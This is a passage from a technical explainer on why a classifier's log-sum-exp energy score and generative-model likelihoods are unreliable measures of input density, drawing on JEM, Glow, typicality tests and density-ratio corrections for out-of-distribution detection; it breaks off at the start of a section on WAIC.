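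Nobody can compute $Z$ for images, because it is a total over every combination of pixel values, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of these values. We can still compare the likelihoods of two pictures under one model, since $Z$ is the same for both and cancels out, but we can't compare likelihoods across models, because each model has its own unknown $Z$.

The log-likelihood of a label, which is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits, therefore contains the new score:

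$$\log p(y \mid x) = f_y(x) - S(x)$$

This identity holds for every classifier, regardless of how it was trained. For the cat picture with logits 3, 1 and 0, the score is 3.17, so the log-likelihood of "cat" is 3 − 3.17 = −0.17. The invented logits for the blurred and rotated cats give scores of 1.96 and 2.00. The clean picture scores well above both, but the blurred picture, which is classified correctly, scores slightly lower than the rotated one, which the classifier mislabels as a chicken.

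### The free function c(x)

Adding the same number $c(x)$ to all the logits of a picture $x$ leaves the softmax unchanged, as adding 10 to the cat's logits did, and $c$ can be any function of the picture. Accuracy, cross-entropy, Brier score and calibration also stay the same, but the log-sum-exp score changes from $S(x)$ to $S(x) + c(x)$. Two classifiers that agree on every probability for every input can therefore have completely different scores, even though their cross-entropy losses are equal.

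Grathwohl and colleagues call this an extra degree of freedom in the logits and propose to use it. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) writes the same freedom as an arbitrary energy of the input that can be added to the class energies without changing the classifier's probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a short proof that log-probabilities can replace the logits at any temperature. This replacement is an extreme case, because it makes the score $\log 1 = 0$ for every input, whether it is a clean photograph or static.

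If the loss does not fix $c(x)$, the training procedure has to. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for the others, and these add up to zero. In the last layer of a network, where each logit is a weighted sum of features, the updates to the weights of the different classes therefore cancel when summed over classes. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, never moves that sum from its random starting value, and weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights) pulls it towards zero. The average logit then stays close to zero for every input. (Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update separately, break the exact cancellation.)

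For logits that average exactly zero over $K$ classes, the identity above gives

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_k \log p_k(x) = \log K + \mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform} \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x))$$

In such a network, the score depends only on the class probabilities, so it adds no information about the picture. It measures how far those probabilities are from equal, weighting the very small ones heavily.

### Two Gaussian classes

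We can compute all the scores exactly in a small example with two-dimensional inputs and two equally common classes. Each class is a round Gaussian with unit variance, one centred at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). The log odds of the right-hand class are $2x_1$, so a classifier with logits $x_1$ for that class and $-x_1$ for the other outputs the true probabilities. On clean data it is right 84.1% of the time and has an NLL of 0.356, and no classifier can do better.

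Suppose every test point keeps its label but moves two units along either the first or the second coordinate. For both moves, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted and clean joint distributions of inputs and labels is half the squared distance, or 2 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). The last three rows of the table give the average log-sum-exp score for three sets of logits that all produce the same softmax.

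| | Clean | First coordinate +2 | Second coordinate +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 57.9% | 84.1% |
| NLL | 0.356 | 1.186 | 0.356 |
| Divergence from clean joint distribution | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Score, logits $(x_1, -x_1)$ | 1.356 | 2.186 | 1.356 |
| Score, logits $\log p(x, y)$ | −3.175 | −4.345 | −5.175 |
| Score, logits $\log p(y \mid x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first move pushes most of the left-hand class across the boundary, so the classifier misclassifies 84% of that class. The second changes a coordinate that the classifier does not use, so accuracy and NLL do not change. The second move is a pure covariate shift, while the first also changes $p(y \mid x)$.

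With logits $(x_1, -x_1)$, the score rises under the harmful move and does not respond to the harmless one. Anyone who read it as a log-density would conclude that the first set of shifted points is more typical of the training data than the training data are. The size of the rise, 0.830, is exactly the rise in the NLL. This follows from the identity, because the average logit of the correct class stays at 1: it goes up by 2 for one class and down by 2 for the other. These logits do not even define a density, since $e^{x_1} + e^{-x_1}$ grows without limit and its total over the plane is infinite. (Pixel values have a fixed range, so images avoid this particular problem.)

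If the logits equal the true $\log p(x, y)$, the score is the true log-density. It falls by 1.17 nats under the first move and by 2.00 under the second, so the harmless shift causes the larger drop. The first move also lowers $\log p(y \mid x)$ by 0.83 nats, which accounts for the rest of its 2-nat divergence, while the second does not lower $\log p(y \mid x)$. Even a perfect input log-likelihood therefore measures how unusual the inputs have become, not how much worse the classifier does on them.

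Adding $x_2$ to both of the logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$ would leave every prediction unchanged, but the score would then rise by 2.00 under the second move, where the true log-density falls by 2.00.

Morteza and Li (2021) give the general form of this counterexample in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, they construct a one-layer network whose class probabilities are exactly right but whose energy does not follow the density. For the two classes here, their formula gives the logits $x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}$.

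### Why the score often falls on corrupted images

The score usually behaves better on real corrupted images than it does for the first move in the example. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) plots the score for CIFAR-10 images at five levels of corruption. As the corruption gets stronger, the score and the accuracy both tend to fall. The score also becomes more variable, so some heavily corrupted images still score high.

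The likeliest explanation starts from the largest logit. Rearranging the identity for the predicted class gives

$$S(x) = \max_k f_k(x) - \log \max_k p(k \mid x)$$

The second term, with its minus sign, is 0.17 at a confidence of 0.84 and 0.01 at 0.99, so for confident predictions the score nearly equals the largest logit. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) states that the score is never below the largest logit and never more than $\log K$ above it. According to a lemma in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the gap also vanishes as the features are scaled up. Apart from a constant, the largest logit is the length of the feature vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them, so the score drops if corruption shortens the feature vector.

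Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) measured this shortening in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained a small four-layer network on handwritten digits and a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, then rotated the test images or added noise to them. In the later layers, the signal leaving each weight matrix shrank consistently as the transformation grew, because the features of transformed images lay less within the few directions to which the weight matrices respond most. The remaining output came mainly from the network's constant terms, which gave roughly the class frequencies of the training data.

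They found the same drift towards a constant output on eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and product reviews. When the classes are balanced, the constant output assigns equal probability to each class. If the logits also average zero, the score approaches its minimum of $\log K$, which is 2.30 for ten classes.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The drift in the outputs is a tendency measured across many datasets, with exceptions such as adversarial inputs (pictures altered on purpose to fool a network). The shrinking of the features has also been measured, but on fewer networks. Kang and colleagues' theorem concerns a simplified network with two classes and no constant terms. It proves that the output is small if the features of the shifted inputs fall outside one narrow direction at some layer, but not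 that the features of blurred photographs do so. In the two-Gaussian example, the first move is along the direction the classifier uses, and the feature gets longer for one class.

The explanation also doesn't use a density. A picture with weak features gets a low score because the classifier responds weakly to it, and an ordinary training picture of an ambiguous object can get a low score for the same reason.

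### Training the density jointly

The density reading becomes legitimate when training includes $\log p(x)$ as well as the labels. Grathwohl and colleagues did this with what they call a joint energy-based model, or JEM. The network is a standard classifier, and the objective is

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy with its sign reversed. The second contains the unknown $Z$, but its gradient needs only samples from the model:

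$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = \nabla_\theta S(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta S(x')\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Each update thus raises the score of real pictures and lowers the score of pictures that the model currently rates as probable. To get such pictures, Grathwohl and colleagues keep a store of 10,000 artificial ones. At each training step they take a batch from it, with an occasional fresh start from pure noise, and change the pixels 20 times in the direction that increases the score, with a little random noise each time. A function $c(x)$ that varied from picture to picture would now change the objective. Only a constant remains free, and $Z$ absorbs it.

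Joint training lowers accuracy, but by less than the headline comparison suggests. JEM reached 92.9% on CIFAR-10, against 95.8% for a standard network of the same family. But the JEM network had no batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations that depends on the other pictures in the batch), and removing this from the standard network lowered its accuracy to 93.6%, only 0.7 points above JEM. On CIFAR-100, joint training lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 72.2%, but the joint model was almost perfectly calibrated while the baseline was badly overconfident.

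Training runs also regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them with a lower learning rate or more regularisation. Since nobody can compute the normalised likelihood, it can be hard to tell whether the model is learning a density at all.

To test the density, they measured how well several scores separate CIFAR-10 pictures from pictures of house numbers (SVHN), the other classes in CIFAR-100, and celebrity faces (CelebA), and from interpolations between CIFAR-10 pictures. The table gives the AUROC.

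| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Interpolations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, log-sum-exp | 67 | 67 | 75 | 65 |
| JEM, highest class probability | 89 | 87 | 79 | 75 |
| JEM, steepness of log-sum-exp | 83 | 82 | 79 | 78 |
| Standard classifier, highest class probability | 93 | 85 | 62 | 77 |
| Glow, $\log p(x)$ | 5 | 55 | 57 | 51 |

Glow, a separate generative model, scores 5 on house numbers because it gives them higher densities than its own training pictures. Generative models show this reversal under several kinds of shift. JEM's input log-likelihood instead ranks the groups in the right order in all four columns, but it is the weakest of the three JEM scores in every column, behind even the highest class probability. The steepness score is minus the length of the gradient of $\log p(x)$ with respect to the pixels. Grathwohl and colleagues introduced it because a picture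 can sit on a narrow peak of high density that contains almost no probability.

*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) tested energy-based models on tables of numbers as well as on images. On most datasets, the basic versions, trained as density models, were no better than other density estimators at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Fitting the density properly makes $S(x)$ a measure of the input's log-likelihood, but does not make $S(x)$ a good detector of unfamiliar inputs.

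Joint training also works for text. In *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on a standard set of classification tasks while also training it to tell real sentences from ones partly rewritten by another language model. Their energy includes the rewriting model's log-probability as a separate term, so the log-sum-exp part learns the log of the ratio between the densities of real and rewritten text. The average calibration error fell from 0.102 to 0.063, while average performance barely changed (0.802 before, 0.807 after). A variant that took the energy from a separate output instead of the logits still reduced the error to 0.073, so most of the calibration gain did not depend on reading a density from the logits.

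### Energy as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Most people who use the log-sum-exp score today take it from a classifier without joint training. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed this as a way to recognise inputs that belong to none of the known classes. The method rejects any input that scores below a threshold, which is set to accept 95% of clean pictures. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and six collections of unfamiliar pictures, it wrongly accepted 33.0% of the unfamiliar pictures on average, against 51.0% when the highest class probability was used instead. The advantage in AUROC was small, 91.9 against 90.9, and the class probability did better on two of the six collections (textures and house numbers).

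Their explanation for the improvement is sensible. The log of the highest class probability is the largest logit minus $S(x)$. Both terms tend to be high for familiar pictures, so the subtraction removes some of the signal. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number have nearly the same confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but scores of 11.19 and 7.11. If the logits average about zero, even this difference is visible in the tiny probabilities of the losing classes.

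They also described energy as "provably aligned" with the density of the inputs, and here the argument is weak. It rests on the observation that training lowers the energy of training pictures. One can check how far this goes by treating the logits of a single picture as free to move. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the score by about

$$\eta \Big( p_y - \sum_k p_k^2 \Big)$$

which is never negative if the correct class already has the highest probability. So training does tend to raise the score of pictures that the classifier gets right. But a density that rises in one place has to fall somewhere else, and nothing in the cross-entropy loss lowers the score of pictures outside the training set. JEM needs its artificial pictures for exactly this purpose. Liu and colleagues themselves offer a fine-tuning method that pushes the energy of a large collection of other photographs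 above a set margin. It cut the share wrongly accepted to 3.3%, and it works by deciding directly where the score should be low, without any estimate of a density.

Their comparison with JEM is the strongest evidence. The log-sum-exp score of an ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 91 on house numbers, 87 on CIFAR-100 and 78 on faces. The same score from JEM, which trains it to be a log-density, reached 67, 67 and 75. The networks differed in other ways, and JEM's sampling is only approximate. Still, the score detected unfamiliar pictures better when it wasn't trained to be a log-density, so its success as a detector isn't evidence for reading it as one.

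Direct inspection also gives evidence against that reading. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) found that, in a normally trained classifier, real pictures have high energy and the low-energy region lies away from them. Changing a picture step by step to lower its energy therefore tends to lead away from realistic pictures.

Morteza and Li tried to repair the score by fitting one Gaussian per class to the trained network's features and using the resulting log-density. With CIFAR-100 as the clean data, this reduced the share of unfamiliar pictures wrongly accepted from 73.6% to 57.0%. With CIFAR-10, it raised the share from 33.0% to 37.2%, although the AUROC improved slightly. The result is still a density of features, so pictures that differ only in ways the network discards get the same value.

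Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, explain why it is hard to get both good class probabilities and a good input density from one set of logits. In a mixture model with one component per class, the parameters that give the best $p(y \mid x)$ generally differ from those that give the best density. They recommend keeping the softmax for the labels and fitting a separate density to the features, in a network constrained to keep different inputs from collapsing onto the same features. Averaged over 25 CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC on house numbers was 94.4 for the entropy of the class probabilities, 94.6 for the log-sum-exp score and 97.9 for the feature density. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 89.4, 88.9 and 91.3. The first two scores perform almost equally well, as one would expect if both are functions of the same probabilities. The feature density was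 also better than the log-sum-exp score at telling clean CIFAR-10 pictures from corrupted ones.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that scores based on logits measure the model's uncertainty about which known label to assign, not whether the input comes from the training distribution. Training does not reward a network for learning features that its classes do not require. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, whose features largely overlapped with those of cats. A distance computed from the features had an AUROC of 54, barely above chance, and the logits are computed from the same features, so they can't recover what the features lack. The second move in the two-Gaussian example is a simple case of the same failure.

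Some recent work still interprets the energy as a measure of input density. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) justifies energy as a measure of uncertainty by a proposition that it is proportional to the negative log of the "model-implied" density. This is true by definition, but the density so defined includes whatever $c(x)$ training produced. *TriScore* (2026) is more careful. It notes that some classes have larger logits than others across all clean data, and subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. This removes a fixed offset per class but leaves any offset that varies from picture to picture, which is the kind that matters for a density.

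Some uses of the score do not require a density. For example, researchers average it over unlabelled test sets to predict accuracy. In *AutoCLIP*, Metzen, Saranrittichai and Mummadi (2023) use it as a smooth version of the maximum. Their method classifies a picture by comparing it with many text descriptions of each class. For each picture, it reweights the descriptions with one step that increases the log-sum-exp of the similarities. This improved accuracy in 85% of the settings they tried, by 0.45 points on average. They also mention the density interpretation, but only for "appropriately trained classifiers".

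## Input likelihoods from generative models and why they can rise under a shift

A separate generative model avoids the free function $c(x)$ that makes the log-sum-exp score hard to interpret. Researchers fit the model to clean inputs, without labels, and compute $\log p(x)$ for each transformed input. The density integrates to one by construction, and the calculation does not use the classifier.

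One common choice is a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network $f$ that maps each picture to a vector of the same size. Training makes these vectors resemble draws from a standard Gaussian, and the log-likelihood follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the Gaussian log-density of the vector, and the second accounts for how much the map stretches space around the picture. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates pictures from a shorter hidden vector, gives only a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. A PixelCNN predicts the pixels one after another and adds up their log-probabilities.

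### House numbers under a model of CIFAR-10

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and used it to score the house numbers in SVHN. They report bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower figures mean higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was on average about 3,300 bits per image higher, although they were unlike any image in the training set.

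The whole distribution of scores lies higher for house numbers, so a few outliers don't explain the gap. VAEs and PixelCNNs show the same reversal, and averaging the likelihoods of five flows did not remove it. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, at 1.833 bits against 2.958. However, a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than house numbers. Pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits under the CIFAR-10 model.

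The SVHN house numbers are a different dataset, but Nalisnick and colleagues also tried a simple transformation that keeps the labels. They reduced the contrast of the pictures by pulling every pixel towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN pictures went up.

### The entropy of the shifted inputs

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal with a standard identity. Let $q$ be the distribution of the shifted inputs and $p$ the model. Adding and subtracting $\log q(x)$ inside the average gives

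$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)]$ measures how widely the shifted inputs spread. If $p$ is the exact density of the clean data, the shift raises the average score whenever it lowers the entropy by more than the divergence it creates.

To illustrate the sizes involved, suppose a clean image consists of 3,072 independent Gaussian values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model matches their distribution exactly. The figures are in nats and rounded.

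| Transformation | Change in entropy | Divergence from clean | Change in average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast cut by 10% | −324 | 32 | +292 |
| Blur: 90% of each value plus 10% of its neighbour | −324 | 47 | +276 |
| Contrast raised by 10% | +293 | 30 | −323 |
| 0.2 added to every value | 0 | 61 | −61 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.5 | +343 | 41 | −384 |

All of these transformations move the data away from the clean distribution, but two of them raise the score. Part of this pattern carries over to real pictures. An invertible transformation changes the entropy by the average log of its volume-scaling factor, so cutting the contrast by 10% lowers the entropy of any continuous distribution over 3,072 values by 324 nats. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees only rearranges its pixels, so it doesn't change the entropy. Under an exact density, this rotation can't raise the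 average score, and neither can independent noise, because it increases the entropy.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to turn a difference in average scores into a bound on how often a shifted picture scores higher than a clean one. If the difference in score (shifted minus clean) has mean $\mu > 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the shifted picture scores higher in at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$ of pairs. In the first row of the table, $\mu$ is 292 and $\sigma$ is 50, so the reduced-contrast picture scores higher in at least 97% of pairs.

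Nalisnick and colleagues reached a similar explanation from a second-order approximation. The house-number dataset, SVHN, has roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10, but its pixel values vary less in every colour channel, so in their words it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For flows whose volume term is the same for every picture, the approximation predicts the reversal for any parameter values, and experiments with such flows showed it.

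Their figures also put a lower limit on the divergence. A Glow model trained on house numbers averages 2.057 bits per dimension on them, and no model can average less than the entropy, so the entropy is at most 2.057 bits. The CIFAR-10 model averages 2.389 bits on the same images, so at least 0.332 bits per dimension must be divergence, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits house numbers badly, but their low entropy keeps the likelihood high.

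The identity shows that a reversal alone is not evidence of a bad model, but it doesn't establish that an exact density of CIFAR-10 would assign higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. That depends on the true entropy of CIFAR-10, for which 3.464 bits is only an upper limit, and on how improbable house numbers are under the true distribution. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms separately, because estimating entropy in so many dimensions is difficult.

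Poor model fit remains a serious rival explanation for why likelihoods can rise under a shift. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional case in which the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem discuss an argument by Zhang and colleagues that starts from the premise that house numbers cannot occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution. An exact model would then give house numbers a log-likelihood of minus infinity, so the finite scores must come from an inexact model. The premise fails if even slight Gaussian noise is added to either dataset, because the two distributions then overlap.

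### Typical inputs

The Gaussian example also shows why the input with the highest density may never occur. The log-density peaks at the all-zero picture, 1,536 nats above the average for clean pictures. But the squared length of a clean picture averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of 78, so nearly all clean pictures lie in a thin shell about 55 units from the centre. The region near the centre has too little volume to contain much of the probability. In information theory, the inputs whose $-\log p(x)$ is close to the entropy of $p$ form the typical set.

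Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test that rejects scores that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of $M$ inputs it computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H \right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ on the training data. Batches resampled from clean validation data set the threshold. In the Gaussian example, individual clean scores have a standard deviation of 39, so a picture with 10% less contrast, 292 nats too high on average, would be easy to catch.

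With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, but only about 1% of clean batches. It needed larger batches to detect subtler differences. With Glow trained on ImageNet, it rejected 2% of batches of two CIFAR-10 images and 74% of batches of 25. With a model trained on celebrity faces, the scores of CIFAR-10 images almost coincided with those of the faces, so no threshold could separate them.

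Such coincidences are easy to construct. In the Gaussian example, reducing the variance of half the pixel values to 0.5 and raising that of the other half to 1.5 leaves the average log-likelihood unchanged, although the shifted distribution diverges from the clean one by 221 nats. An unusually high log-likelihood can therefore be evidence of a shift, but a typical one doesn't rule out a shift.

### Changing the coordinates

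Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a problem that improving the model cannot remove. A density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates. Suppose a brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$, so brighter values have higher density. Recording $x^2$ instead makes the density 1 everywhere, which removes the ranking. Recording $x^3$ makes the density $2/(3x)$, which reverses the ranking, even though each brightness is as frequent as before and $x$ can be recovered from $x^3$. At $x = 0.9$ and $x = 0.3$, the original densities are 1.8 and 0.6, while the densities in the cubed coordinate are 0.74 and 2.22.

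Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any positive, continuous score, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score at every point. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. Mapping the data to a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't determine which inputs count as unusual, and typicality tests have the same problem.

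In one illustration, nearly all of an image's pixels are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. A human viewer notices the white pixels immediately. But the white pixels occupy a region of colour space about a thousand times smaller than the dark ones do, so both have the same density, and an exact density model instead flags a rarer dark grey.

The argument shows that a low density in pixel coordinates does not guarantee that an input is unusual. That conclusion requires assuming that equal volumes of pixel space deserve equal weight, and anyone who uses the score has to defend this assumption about pictures. The argument does not show that pixel densities fail on any particular set of photographs. Its construction applies to continuous inputs, but a similar arbitrariness enters with discrete inputs through the choice of categories.

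### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

Dividing by a second density $r$ removes the dependence on coordinates, because both densities change by the same factor. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that it also removes the entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x) - \log r(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The difficulty is choosing $r$, because each choice amounts to a guess about the shifted inputs. Ren and colleagues trained a background model on randomly perturbed clean data, while Schirrmeister and colleagues trained theirs on 80 million small images. Serrà and colleagues used the length of the compressed image file as a stand-in for $-\log r(x)$, which removes the likelihood advantage of simple images.

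Li and colleagues extend their criticism of logit-based scores to generative models, arguing that detection requires a density ratio. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input comes from the shifted distribution depends on $q(x)/p(x)$, its density under the shifted distribution divided by its density under the clean one, and $p(x)$ alone does not determine this ratio. In their example, clean data come from a Gaussian centred at 0 and shifted data from one centred at 2, both with unit variance. Scoring with the exact clean density gives an AUROC of 86. A badly wrong model, a Gaussian centred far to the left, gives 92 because it ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie.

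Li and colleagues found the same conflict with real features. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to a network's ImageNet features and then worsened its covariance matrices step by step. The mixture kept getting better at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Success at detection is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the density well.

### Adding noise according to similarity

Kim and Yoon (2026) change the entropy term directly in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. They first added Gaussian noise only to the house-number images, and the AUROC of a flow trained on CIFAR-10 rose close to 100 once the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.01. The result shows that entropy matters, but the method requires knowing in advance which images are shifted.

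Their practical method replaces that knowledge with a measure of similarity. A fixed ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet, turns every clean training picture into a feature vector. For a test picture, $\lambda$ is the highest cosine similarity between its features and the stored vectors. The method adds noise with standard deviation $0.4(1 - \lambda)$ to the test picture, so unfamiliar pictures get more noise. The score is the flow's log-likelihood for the noisy picture.

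The table gives the AUROC on four of their ten dataset pairs. The clean dataset comes first in each heading.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 3 | 100 | 58 | 98 |
| Corrected for compressed file size | 79 | 99 | 57 | 34 |
| Ratio to a background model | 85 | 96 | 18 | 9 |
| Typicality, single inputs | 89 | 99 | 61 | 97 |
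| Noise scaled by similarity | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Similarity alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The older corrections repair the well-known reversal, but two of them ruin the score when digits are the clean data and clothing is the shift. Kim and Yoon's method works in both directions, but most of its success comes from the similarity, which does about as well alone, without any density model, as the last row shows. A variant that discards the picture and gives the flow only noise of the chosen strength also does about as well, although that noise carries no information about the picture except its similarity.

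Kim and Yoon tested whether the flow adds anything when the similarity is weak. They drew artificial similarities with an AUROC of about 76, and the combined score reached 78 to 82 on three pairs with SVHN as the clean data. The flow added little on corrupted handwritten digits, which are closer to the blur and noise found in practice. Compared with similarity alone, the combined score gained at most 0.9 points (for brightness) and lost 2.0 for scaling. Its AUROC was above 96 for 11 of 15 corruptions, but only 62 for rotation, 70 for shear, 70 for translation and 77 for scaling. These four low scores fit the entropy argument, since moving or turning a digit hardly changes its entropy. They also show that the pretrained features respond weakly to such changes.

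### Tabular data

Reversals seem much less common outside images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained a simple flow on half of the normal rows in each of 47 tables and used its likelihood to find anomalies among the rest. The flow's mean AUROC was 85.8, compared with 83.6 for the best of 13 other detectors.

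They count a reversal only if most of the other detectors beat the flow and each of those does so by a substantial margin. This separates a failure of likelihood from a table that is hard for every method, but the criterion is demanding because a single detector that beats the flow by a tiny margin can rule out a case. On a table of yeast data, the flow's AUROC was below 50, so anomalies usually had higher likelihoods than normal points. Seven of the 13 other detectors did better, but one did so by only 0.0002, so the case did not count.

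They attribute the rarity to low dimension and weak correlation between features. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. The Gaussian example supports the first explanation. Shrinking every value by 10% gives an AUROC of nearly 0 with 3,072 values but about 32 with 20 values, because there are fewer small gains to add up. The reversal is weaker in low dimension, but it still occurs.

The choice of representation may matter as much as the type of data. Kim and colleagues also trained flows on feature vectors that pretrained networks had extracted from images, and likelihood again worked well. On features from MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits, likelihood reached an AUROC of 89.5, the highest of the seven methods compared.

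### Batches and the inner nodes of probabilistic circuits

A single log-likelihood can miss a shift whose effects cancel, as in the Gaussian case where half the variances are lowered and half are raised. Scoring the two halves separately would reveal the shift, because the average log-likelihood rises by 384 nats for one half and falls by 384 for the other. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply this idea to probabilistic circuits. These models combine simple distributions over single variables by repeated multiplication and averaging, so each inner node gives an exact probability for some subset of the variables.

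Their test averages the node probabilities over a batch and measures how far these averages are from the values expected under the circuit. Those values and an approximate threshold can be computed from the circuit without held-out clean data. They trained each circuit on one class and used the other classes as shifted inputs. The table shows averages over five tabular datasets, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

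| Test | Shifted batches of 10 detected | Shifted batches of 100 detected | Clean batches of 1,000 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner nodes | 71.6% | 98.7% | 17.8% |
| Likelihood of the whole input | 27.6% | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| Typicality | 35.2% | 60.8% | 75.3% |
| Kernel comparison with samples from the circuit | 68.1% | 97.9% | 80.7% |

The inner nodes help a great deal with small batches but not with single inputs, where the test detected only 4% of shifts. As the last column shows, all four tests begin to reject clean data when batches are large enough, because no circuit fits the clean data exactly and a large batch makes the misfit detectable. For full-resolution handwritten digits, the inner-node test rejected 82.3% of clean batches of 1,000. A user therefore can't tell from a rejection alone whether the inputs have shifted or the model was slightly wrong from the start.

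### Input density and the classifier's mistakes

The density of a picture under a generative model does not depend on which classifier receives it. Fine-tuning a classifier on the LAION-C distortions made it far more accurate on them, but could not change the density of those pictures under a model of the clean data. In the two-Gaussian example, the exact log-density fell further under the harmless move than under the harmful one. In the 3,072-value example, cutting the contrast by 10% raises the log-likelihood by 292 nats, but a linear classifier without an offset makes exactly the same decisions. An upside-down 6 can have the same density as an ordinary 9, even though the answer "9" is a mistake because the picture is still labelled 6.

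Li and colleagues add that engineers design classifiers to ignore many shifts. Convolutional networks, for example, respond similarly to an object wherever it appears in an image. Detecting a shift and classifying well despite it are therefore separate aims, and they can conflict. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about other photographs, it detected most new classes better, but its accuracy on label-preserving shifts fell by over 10%.

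Classifiers may still make more mistakes on unusual inputs in practice. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020) reports a characterisation, based on statistical hypothesis tests, that covers adversarial inputs, inputs from other distributions and ordinary test mistakes. Checking how closely a density score follows a given classifier's errors requires labelled transformed images.

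Under covariate shift, the accuracy of any classifier can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, which is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats, plausible for a small table, limits the change to 10 percentage points. For the picture with 10% less contrast, the divergence is 32 nats and the limit is 400 points, which is useless. Calculating the limit also requires the divergence, which can't be obtained from an average log-likelihood without knowing the entropy of the shifted inputs.

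## Information criteria and the two meanings of WAIC

The formula for the ensemble WAIC score comes from Watanabe's criterion, one of a family of corrections developed because training loss underestimates the loss on new data.

### Why the training loss is too low

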